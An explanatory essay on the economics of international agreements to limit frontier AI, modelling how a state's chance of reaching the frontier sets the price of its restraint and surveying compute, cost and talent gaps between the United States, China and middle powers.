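# How a State's Chance of Reaching the AI Frontier Affects the Price of Its Restraint

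## What a state gives up when it agrees not to build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given date. Since 2022, researchers in AI governance have drafted or modelled agreements under which states would accept limits on building such systems in return for access to other countries' models, computing power, money or protection. Much of this work borrows from nuclear diplomacy, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which promised help with civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

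In the simplest version of the bargain, a government promises that nobody on its territory will train an AI system above a stated size, and it lets inspectors check. In exchange, it keeps or gains the use of AI that others have built.

"Size" here means the size of the training run. An AI model gets its abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well. Researchers measure this training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as many. Belfield writes that another ten-thousandfold increase is possible by 2030, in a data centre that would draw as much power as a city of a million people.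 Drafters write their limits in FLOP because the amount of arithmetic can be estimated before training, while a model's abilities can't be reliably predicted.

A state that agrees not to build frontier AI gives up the freedom to try, which is the forgone option. It usually has no frontier system to hand over. The option's value depends partly on the state's success probability (p), the chance that its programme would reach the frontier if it seriously tried. A state with a low p should in principle have a lower reservation price, the smallest compensation it would accept for signing. Because the frontier moves, a state that in 2028 matches the best systems of 2026 has a near-frontier system and may be no closer to the lead than when it started.

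### What the proposals ask for and what they offer

The most demanding proposal sets the same limit for everyone, including the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let a developer do more with the same amount of computation.

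These limits are far below the frontier. GPT-4 took twenty times the permitted amount of training compute, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a hundred times as many chips would get there in about a week, for roughly $50 million in hardware. Plenty of governments could afford that. Agreeing to the limits would therefore stop a state from training mid-sized models that it could otherwise build, and that loss is no smaller for a state with no realistic path to the frontier.

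In return, members may keep their AI chips under supervision, run existing models on them and buy more. Non-members who try to buy the same chips face a presumption of denial. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering hesitant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing economic sanctions if those offers fail. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage or military strikes against anyone, member or not, who seems to be building superintelligence. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters when it goes. Because it cannot simply return to building frontier AI, a state gives up more by joining than it would by pausing for a few years.

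*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which only the state that is behind stops its research. Two states accumulate AI knowledge over an open-ended series of rounds. In each round a state can pay for research, which sometimes yields a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that hurts both. Any discovery may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race and then rewards the winner and harms the loser in every later round. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the terms, the deal ends for good.

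The leader is then sure of arriving first, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents. In this model, technology also works better than cash as payment. A laggard that takes cash and sits out falls further behind each time the leader makes a discovery. Eventually it can no longer threaten to catch up, and the leader has no more reason to pay. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A lump sum fails because the laggard can keep the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to catch up, which gives the leader a reason to honor the deal. However, Stafford and Trager also found cases in which only a cash deal holds.

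Their historical example is the NPT. By the end of 1966 Washington and Moscow had agreed that the treaty should stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but had offered little to the states that would go without them. Many of those states objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added articles on sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Dane Swango, for example, argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and points out that it also shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. The treaty's text, however, gives every party a right to take part in the exchange of civilian nuclear technology, whether or not that party could ever have built a weapon.

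Two other proposals let members keep building frontier AI if they follow common rules. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous systems and the hardware behind them away from non-members. The benefits compensate members for following the rules. Receiving states could choose among subsidised access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, support for domestic expertise, and cash. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips or model files and then leave the agreement with them, a risk in every scheme of this kind. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines similar elements but puts more weight on distributing benefits fairly to poorer countries.

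Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states whose regulation of frontier AI satisfied an international agency. New generations of chips replace old ones within months or a few years, so no state could escape the condition for long by stockpiling. This is a peculiar inducement because the countries that make the chips also set the terms, and they offer a compliant state relief from a restriction they themselves maintain. Joining looks attractive mainly because the agreement makes staying out worse. Belfield expects that large chip importers without such regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent the agreement.

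*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what the paying side hopes to gain. Some advocates of sharing want faster growth in poorer countries, and some want those countries to have more say over the technology. Leading states may also have their own reasons to share, and these are close to the bargain discussed here. If leaders credibly promised a share of AI profits and useful technologies, losing the race would hurt less, and a state behind the frontier might do better by cutting its own AI spending than by entering a contest it would probably lose. But shared technology can also narrow the gap and tempt a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and Trager's deal holds the gap constant to prevent this. Even so, when the leader cannot observe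 the laggard's research, the laggard can gain from secret research under some conditions, and the leader then will not share.

The GovAI report also identifies a risk that estimates of p leave out. A state that relies on foreign models depends on a supplier who can raise the price, attach conditions or cut off access. If the supplier breaks its word, the state may be more exposed than if it had never signed. Concern about this dependence is one reason for the interest in sovereign AI, meaning models or infrastructure that a state controls and others cannot switch off. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, has advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for sovereign computing power at the frontier. This approach involves no treaty, but it similarly offers other governments good access now in the hope that they will feel less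 need to build frontier AI themselves.

The value of such offers depends on what a state could get without them. In a summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for access to advanced models are falling fast. An offer of ordinary commercial access would add little to what states can already get. To persuade a government, the leaders would have to offer something the market does not supply, such as guaranteed computing capacity or a supply contract that they could not easily revoke.

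### Who is at the frontier

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an American lead of around seven months, and Scher and colleagues put it at about six months in late 2025. No other state has a frontier system, though in January 2025 Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities and could eventually join the leaders. Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would need a couple of years to catch up. It is therefore unclear how much nearly all other states would give up by agreeing not to build frontier AI, especially the middle powers, which have real economic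 or technical weight.

### Paying for a long shot

Should a state be paid for an option that it would probably never have exercised successfully?

Even a state that is unlikely to reach the frontier may give up something valuable by agreeing not to try. If frontier AI turns out to be as valuable as its developers expect, even a small chance of having it is worth something, and a government that signs away that chance can reasonably ask for compensation. It also gives up things that do not depend on reaching the frontier, such as mid-sized models of its own and some independence from foreign suppliers. Its chance may also improve if a treaty stops the leaders, because a state outside the treaty could then catch up with time and money. For that reason, Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must cover every country. A state's promise not to build frontier AI could be worth a good deal once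 the leaders have stopped, even if it seems almost worthless while they are still advancing.

One argument against paying a state that is far behind is that the payment would not change what it does. Stafford and Trager describe a Hopeless Laggard effect, in which a state that is far enough behind gives up the race without any payment if ordinary AI research brings only modest returns. Where the returns are higher, the laggard may keep racing however far behind it is, but a leader with a long lead may then see too little danger to make a deal. In one of their worked examples, with high stakes, both sides accept the bargain only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard prefers to race if it is one discovery behind, and the leader prefers not to share if the gap is three or more. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyses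 when two rivals would enter an AI treaty. In that analysis, the state with the better chance of winning has the stronger reason to stay out, so the state that is behind may have to offer concessions to bring it in, rather than receive them.

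## How the chance of success enters the price

A government deciding whether to sign must compare the agreement with what it would do otherwise. Suppose that outside the agreement it can either import AI or try to build its own. Imports are worth M to the country over the years ahead. A programme costs C. With probability p it reaches the frontier, which is worth F, and with probability q it produces only a near-frontier system, worth N. If it does neither, the country imports AI after all, having already spent C.

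Trying is then worth pF + qN + (1 − p − q)M − C, while importing from the start is worth M. Subtracting one from the other gives the value of the forgone option, O:

O = p(F − M) + q(N − M) − C

F and N matter only as improvements on M, so a country with good, cheap access to foreign models has less to gain from building its own. If O is negative, the government would not start the programme anyway, so it loses nothing by promising not to. The option is therefore worth max(0, O), the larger of zero and O.

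### A worked example

In an illustrative case, F − M is $2,000 billion, N − M is $100 billion, q is 30% and the programme's cost, C, is $60 billion. The chance of a near-frontier system is worth 30% of $100 billion, or $30 billion, which covers half the cost. The chance of reaching the frontier has to cover the other $30 billion.

| Success probability (p) | p(F − M) | q(N − M) | C | Value of the option |
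|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 30 | 60 | 0 (the sum is −10) |
| 1.5% | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 2% | 40 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 5% | 100 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 10% | 200 | 30 | 60 | 170 |

If a state's chance of success is below 1.5%, its option is worth nothing. Above that, each extra percentage point adds 20 to the option's value. A state with a 10% chance is five times as likely to succeed as a state with a 2% chance, but its option is worth seventeen times as much, because both would pay the same 60 for their programmes. Near the threshold, small errors in estimating the chance matter a great deal. If the true chance is 1.5% and the government thinks it is 2%, it will ask for 10 to give up an option that is worth nothing.

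A cost of 60 is roughly in line with what the leading companies spend. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $60 billion would last about eighteen months. OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). A newcomer might well need more than 60, since it would be chasing companies whose budgets are still growing. If C were 150, the threshold would rise to 6%.

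A state that reaches the frontier must also keep up with it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of what AI independence can mean for smaller states, that this takes reinvestment that compounds every year and know-how that money alone does not buy. F must therefore be the value of frontier AI after subtracting these later costs, or the calculation will overstate the programme's value.

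The threshold disappears if near-frontier systems are valuable enough. If N − M were 250 instead of 100, the chance of reaching the near-frontier would be worth 75, and the programme would be worth running even if p were zero. That is why the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model sometimes keeps racing however far behind it is. Such a state would want compensation for a broad ban on AI development, but very little of it would be for giving up its chance of reaching the frontier.

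### From the option to the reservation price

Most proposed agreements offer some form of access to AI. If that access is worth A, signing gains the state A − M before anybody pays it anything, and other compensation only has to make up the remainder:

reservation price = max(0, O) − (A − M)

If the agreement improves a state's access by 10, the state with a 2% chance of reaching the frontier would sign without further payment, while the state with a 10% chance would still want 160. A state below the threshold would sign in return for any improvement. But even a state with no chance of reaching the frontier would need compensation if the agreement left it with worse access than it could buy outside.

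M is less certain than it was. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. If the risk of another such order lowers M by 50 and leaves F and N unchanged, the option rises from 10 to 26 for the state at 2%, because its own programme would now spare it from relying on worse imports. But if the agreement guarantees the old quality of access, A − M becomes 50 and the reservation price is −24, so the state gains by signing even if nobody pays it. If the supplier can revoke the promised access just as easily, the guarantee is worth nothing and the price is 26.

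Political scientists have made similar calculations for nuclear weapons. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models the NPT as a purchase, in which the nuclear powers buy other states' right to build a bomb. A state joins if the payment at least equals what it has at stake in its rivalry with a neighbour, minus the cost of building the weapon, minus any penalty for staying out. The model assumes that any state that decides to build a bomb succeeds. A state that might spend the money and fail should accept less, by an amount that depends on p.

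Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, studies deals in which a state receives concessions for not arming. If building costs enough, the state won't build and needs no concessions, which is the zero in the formula. In a middle range of costs, the other side makes concessions in line with the programme's value, and both can gain because nobody spends the money. In the AI example, the state with a 10% chance of success would spend 60 for an expected benefit of 230, so it should accept 170. If its gain were entirely the other side's loss, the other side would pay up to 230 to prevent the programme, and the two could divide the 60 saved. They might have to keep dividing it, since the state can threaten to build again next year. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, a blog post on the same theory, describes compensation that continues in every period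 for this reason.

A treaty that offers every state the same terms has to offer enough to win over the state with the highest price. Verdier thinks that some countries, including Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco, would probably have given up the nuclear option for much less than the NPT offered. If nine states each have a 2% chance of reaching the frontier and a tenth has a 10% chance, a uniform offer that brings in all ten would cost 1,700, while separate deals would cost 260. The nuclear powers used both approaches. The treaty was enough for states that gave up little, while several others signed only after a superpower had added a security guarantee or a threat. Separate deals take longer to negotiate, and the paying side has to know each state's odds to price them.

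### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Suppose the state believes its p is 10%, the paying side believes it is 2%, and they agree on everything else in the formula. The state will not sign for less than 170, but the paying side thinks 10 should be enough, which leaves them 160 apart.

The state may be better informed. It knows how good its engineers are and how much money it is prepared to spend, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models this kind of private information about capabilities. The state also has a reason to exaggerate, because each percentage point it adds to the other side's estimate is worth another 20. Or it may sincerely overrate its chances, as governments often do with ambitious programmes.

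A paying side that cannot tell which of these is true may reasonably make an offer that the state might refuse. Spaniel made this point about nuclear programmes in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford. Suppose the paying side thinks the state's real odds are equally likely to be 2% or 10%. An offer of 170 is certain to succeed. An offer of 10 costs far less, but half the time the state will refuse it and start building. The low offer is still the better bet unless the state's promise is worth more than 330 to the paying side.

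The state could settle the argument by making visible progress, but too much progress may weaken its bargaining position. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, argues that states have the most bargaining power when they first become able to produce the material for a bomb. Further progress makes the threat more believable but a promise to stop less so, since a mature programme is hard to abandon. If AI programmes work the same way, a state's reservation price will keep rising with p even after the other side has begun to doubt that the state would stop.

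In a study of nuclear deals, Bas and Coe found that states tend to reach them either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early deal and continue its programme. A state that is behind in AI could likewise refuse a price that is fair at today's odds because it expects its odds, and its price, to rise. It would have to keep spending money while it waited, and its odds might fall instead.

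### What the agreement still permits

The analysis so far assumes that the state gives up its whole programme. Many agreements could ban frontier systems but still allow near-frontier ones, which would let the state keep part of its programme.

A programme that aims only for near-frontier AI should cost less. Woodward and Rogoyski note that any given level of capability quickly becomes cheaper to reach, so a determined state can always build last year's model. Suppose such a programme costs 25 and has the same 30% chance of producing a system worth 100 more than imports. Its expected value after costs is 30 − 25, or 5, which the state keeps if the ban covers only frontier systems. The loss from the ban then falls from 10 to 5 for the state at 2%, but only from 170 to 165 for the state at 10%.

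The cheaper programme also matters for a state with no chance of reaching the frontier. That state's option is worth zero in the table because the only programme included there costs 60. If the state could have run the smaller programme, it would lose 5 under a ban that covers near-frontier systems. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be a ban of this kind, because its limits are far below today's frontier. Compensation under such a treaty can't fall to zero just because a state is far behind.

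An agreement may also end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. A state that signed would be postponing its attempt at the frontier. Training compute would be capped, but better data and methods would let the state's developers legally build more capable models each year while it waited. If the state at 10% got its option back unchanged after ten years, and valued future money at 5% less for each year of delay, the option would be worth about 104 today, so the state would have lost 66 instead of 170.

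It is a large assumption that the state's odds would be unchanged after those ten years. They would probably have fallen sharply if the leaders had kept advancing, and might have improved if the leaders had stopped too.

### Why average odds and average prizes mislead

Nobody knows how hard it will be to follow the leaders or how much frontier AI will be worth. Estimating the average chance of success and the average value of frontier AI separately, then multiplying them, works only if the two are independent, and they probably are not.

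Where followers can easily copy the leaders, a middle power has a reasonable chance of catching up, but so do many other states, and a system that many states can build gives none of them much of an advantage. Winning is worth most where the leaders pull away. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes how a small initial lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence, puts the follower's market share near zero if the winner takes everything. A state that starts behind would gain an enormous amount by winning such a race, but it is very unlikely to win.

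Multiplying the average p by the average prize, F − M, can overstate the expected prize. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, following is easy, so p is 10% and the prize is 200. In the other, the winner takes nearly everything, so p is 0.2% and the prize is 5,000. These numbers are again illustrative, with prizes in billions of dollars. The expected prize is 20 in the first world and 10 in the second, which averages to 15. But the average p is 5.1% and the average prize is 2,600, and their product is about 133, nearly nine times the correct figure. Nearly all of the 133 comes from combining the first world's odds with the second world's prize. The calculation omits the covariance between the odds and the prize, which is about −118 here.

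The mistake can reverse the decision. If the near-frontier chance is still worth 30 and the programme still costs 60, the correct total is −15, and the state gives up nothing by signing. Multiplying the averages instead makes the option appear to be worth about 103. A government could reach that figure in good faith by asking one group of advisers for the country's odds and another for the value of frontier AI.

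Researchers who vary one assumption at a time run the same risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything. The gap between the states sets their odds of winning, and a separate number sets how much the winner gains over the loser. Keeping the two separate helps show what each does, but anyone who wanted a price from such a model would have to choose gaps and advantages that could plausibly occur together.

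An average can also understate an option's value. Suppose a state's 2% chance of success averages two possibilities, a one-in-five chance that its odds are 10% and a four-in-five chance that they are zero. If it must commit all 60 at the start, the option is worth 10, as before. If a cheap pilot would reveal which odds it has, the state can stop after bad news and go ahead after good news. The option is then worth a fifth of 170, or 34, minus the cost of the pilot. Even a state whose average odds were 1%, below the threshold, could have a valuable option if it could learn more before spending most of the money. Such a state could reasonably ask for something, provided that a pilot could show whether it had a chance. A pilot that showed only that the country could train a small model would be little evidence of that.

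### Trying, and trying and succeeding

In the formula, p is the chance that the state succeeds if it seriously tries. Forecasters are more likely to estimate the chance that a country will have a frontier system by a given date, such as 2030. That estimate combines the chance that the country tries with the chance that it then succeeds.

Suppose a government has a one-in-five chance of launching a programme, which would then have a 10% chance of success. A good forecaster would put the overall chance of success at 2%. Putting that 2% into the formula gives an option worth 10, which is too low because the calculation counts the full cost of 60 for a programme that the state will probably never start. The government has a one-in-five chance of using an option worth 170, so its expected loss from signing is 34.

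In a negotiation, the state might still ask for 170, on the grounds that it could decide to launch the programme next month and the agreement would take away its freedom to do so. The paying side could object that, four times out of five, it would be paying for restraint it was going to get for nothing. Both have a point, and the formula can't settle the disagreement because it applies to a government that always starts a programme worth starting. Real governments may not, because parliament refuses the money or ministers have other priorities.

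An offer of payment can also change the chance that a state tries to reach the frontier. According to Volpe, American intelligence noted in 1975 that several allies had used the prospect of nuclear weapons to seek concessions from Washington. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea wanted more military support, and Japan wanted Okinawa back. Volpe doubts that states pay for expensive nuclear projects simply to have something to bargain with. But if payments were large and went only to states with AI programmes, a government that had never planned to build frontier AI would have a reason to start.

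### States that fear domination

Some governments would reject the use of expected value, which treats a 2% chance of 2,000 as equal to a certain 40. That may suit an investor with many bets, but a country can't spread the risk of losing its independence in the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that some actors will see AI as a contest in which coming second means complete subordination. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* rates middle powers' chances in a race to superintelligence as slim. It calls the alternative, backing a superpower, the "Vassal's Wager", because a middle power would have no recourse against its patron even if the patron won. A government that believed this might value a 2% chance of controlling its own future above any payment.

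Part of the answer is that the formula can include the fear of domination. A state that only imports AI may be dominated, so the fear lowers M and raises F − M. Roussel and colleagues likewise count subordination as part of what the loser suffers when the winner's advantage is large. In the two-worlds example, suppose the state dreads domination so much that the prize in the winner-takes-nearly-all world is worth 50,000 to it instead of 5,000. The expected prize rises from 15 to 60, and an option that was worth nothing is now worth 30. These increases are small next to the change in the prize, because domination is most likely in the world where the state's own odds are only 0.2%.

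The chance of success matters even to a government that only wants to minimise its risk of being dominated. Suppose it puts that risk at 50% if it does nothing. A programme with a 2% chance of success, which would prevent domination if it succeeded, lowers the risk to 49%. An agreement that provided secure access and protection and lowered the risk to 45% would be better for this government, even if it included no payment.

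Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that middle powers host data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy stakes in the leading companies, and keep open the possibility of supplying chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. These measures use things that some middle powers already have. Forethought does not recommend that middle powers develop frontier AI themselves, because that would depend on catching up with the United States, which seems very hard.

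This reply works only if the protection lasts. Forethought worries that the United States, once it had superintelligence, might be strong enough to do without its allies and stop honouring the bargain. It therefore proposes that the allies demand a means of disabling American data centres, which Washington would surely resist. Without such a means, an agreement that restrained only the followers could leave a state more exposed than if it had run its own programme and failed. That state would be right to refuse money, however low its chance of success, and to ask for limits on the leaders instead.

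## How far most states are behind in compute, money and talent

A state's chance of reaching the frontier depends partly on how much computing power and money it has, and on how many of its people know how to train large models. Outside the United States and China, most states have far too little computing power and money, and many of their leading researchers have gone abroad.

### Why a frontier developer needs so much compute

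A company can spread the work of running a finished model across many buildings, and the cost rises with the number of users. But training uses tens of thousands of chips at once, and they constantly exchange results, so developers put them close together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of training also does not depend on how many users a country has. A country of five million people would pay as much to train a frontier model as a country of three hundred million.

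Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 of the sites where this work happens. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, which cost about $7 billion with their supporting hardware, and drew as much power as 250,000 households. The performance of the leading sites had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, about half from using more chips and half from better ones. If that continues, the leading site in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main obstacle, and think developers may respond by splitting training runs between several sites.

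The final training run is a small part of a developer's computing. Abecassis and colleagues put the cost of the leading run in 2025 at about $0.5 billion. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026), so a run of that size would have taken about 3% of that spending. Some of the rest went to serving customers, but a developer with no customers would still need far more computing than the final run uses.

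Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay on what a serious attempt by middle powers would take, explains where the rest goes. Researchers run experiments to find out which methods work before they commit to a large run. They also train a model further after its initial training, for example on programming tasks, and this post-training has become much more expensive since 2025. Developers also run their own AI agents, which write and test much of the code for the next model. Leicht therefore thinks the few million dollars often quoted for the final run of a Chinese model such as DeepSeek R1 are a misleading guide to the cost of a programme. A state that could afford only one large run would have to get its methods right the first time, or copy them from somebody who had already done the experiments.

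### Where the chips are and who can use them

In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded, and China had 15%. Countries that used to be strong in scientific supercomputing, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, had very little. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the national shares are broadly right.

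Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents (units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip) in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined. These counts can't be complete, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million at the end of that year. The ratios are more useful than the totals. The United States had nearly fourteen times as much compute as the other six G7 countries combined, and China had about three times as much.

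Newer figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from October 2026, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The American share is still rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts it at 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

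Even China has trouble building at the largest scale. Of the more than 60 very large AI data centres that companies had opened or begun building by July 2026, only three were in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

These shares describe where the chips are, but ownership is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), excluding smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which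 would be about a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Access to chips differs from ownership, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic probably had access to at least a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, mostly through Amazon and Google.

The computing capacity a country hosts is therefore a poor measure of what its government could use. A data centre on its territory may belong to an American company that has already promised the capacity to American developers. The government could requisition the chips in an emergency, but it would have to buy replacements from the United States, which the seizure would have offended. If it rents capacity abroad, the owner's government can stop the rental. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* notes that a nationally owned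 data centre only shifts a country's exposure from American cloud companies to other American technology, and that it is hard to picture any near-term project outside China that avoids this.

The most relevant quantity for p is the compute that a state could count on using for several years. For most states, that is less than the compute they host.

Current plans would still leave most states far behind in compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that in 2031 Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI compute, China 15%, and all other countries except the United States 11% combined. Multi-gigawatt projects announced in those other countries total almost 24 gigawatts (GW), more than the 21 GW projected for Europe, though developers may never finish some of them.

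States with little compute have mostly chosen smaller projects. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 national efforts to train models below the frontier from scratch, and many more countries adapt open models to their own languages. The United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026 from Epoch AI's database of notable models.

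### What a frontier programme would cost

Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the leading training run and of the leading cluster, the group of linked chips used for such a run.

| Cost in $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The cluster figures look too low. Colossus had already cost $7 billion by March 2025, and if the cost of leading sites kept growing 1.9-fold a year, as Pilz and colleagues measured, the leading site would cost about $48 billion by March 2028. On either set of figures, a government that approved a budget in 2025 to match the leader's cluster would need about seven times as much by 2028.

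A leading company also needs more than one cluster. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Epoch AI expected global capital spending on AI, led by the large American cloud companies, to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. By comparison, Abecassis and colleagues put the European Union's public commitments to AI computing at a little over €20 billion.

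Leicht, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, estimates that a programme that could compete would cost a coalition of democracies $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost over four years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers to use in the meantime | 25 |
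| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Buying up about half of the coalition's existing AI companies | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Access to foreign AI agents until the project has its own | 3 |
| Payments to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The political spending is larger than the wage bill. It would subsidise electricity for industry, compensate people harmed by the project, and fund regions that host data centres. Leicht calls it a package of bribes, and includes it because a project that takes years to produce anything has to survive elections.

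Leicht claims only to have the right order of magnitude, and the hardware estimate may well be too small. The 3 million chips would need 5–6 GW of power. According to Epoch AI, outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have that much by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expects to have at least 10 GW in 2027. A coalition that started now would finish in about 2030 with roughly what one leading company has today. Leicht answers that the coalition would have few customers at first and could use nearly all its chips for research. This is reasonable for the early years, but he also wants the project to sell its models eventually, since sales let the American companies keep reinvesting. By then it would need chips for customers too.

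In the earlier worked example, a programme that cost $60 billion was worth starting if p was above 1.5%. If it cost $500 billion and nothing else changed, p would have to be above 23.5%. A coalition could justify starting at lower odds, because it would count the gains of all its members and would own a company and data centres that it could sell. A middle power acting alone would have to bear the whole cost and could count only its own gain.

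### Whether money can buy the people

The main evidence for optimism about talent is that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or currently work in a country other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that middle powers could "call home" many, perhaps most, of them by offering good salaries, enough computing power and a project worth joining.

The number shows that the ties exist, but it is weak evidence of how many people would move. It includes anyone born in France or India who has spent twenty years in California. Citations also reflect published work, much of it old, while the frontier companies keep many of their current methods secret. A highly cited professor may never have run a large training project. Having many researchers for a country's size doesn't help much either. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per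 head in the world, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but neither has a frontier developer.

Leicht would hire mainly from the frontier companies. Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, which Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage", so a newcomer that hired enough of them would not have to start from nothing. His plan sets aside $2.5 billion for about seven founders to share and $5–8 million a year for each of 150 senior researchers. It also includes about 3,000 other technical staff. A government project cannot offer shares that might multiply in value, so it would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in stock. Leicht adds $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving.

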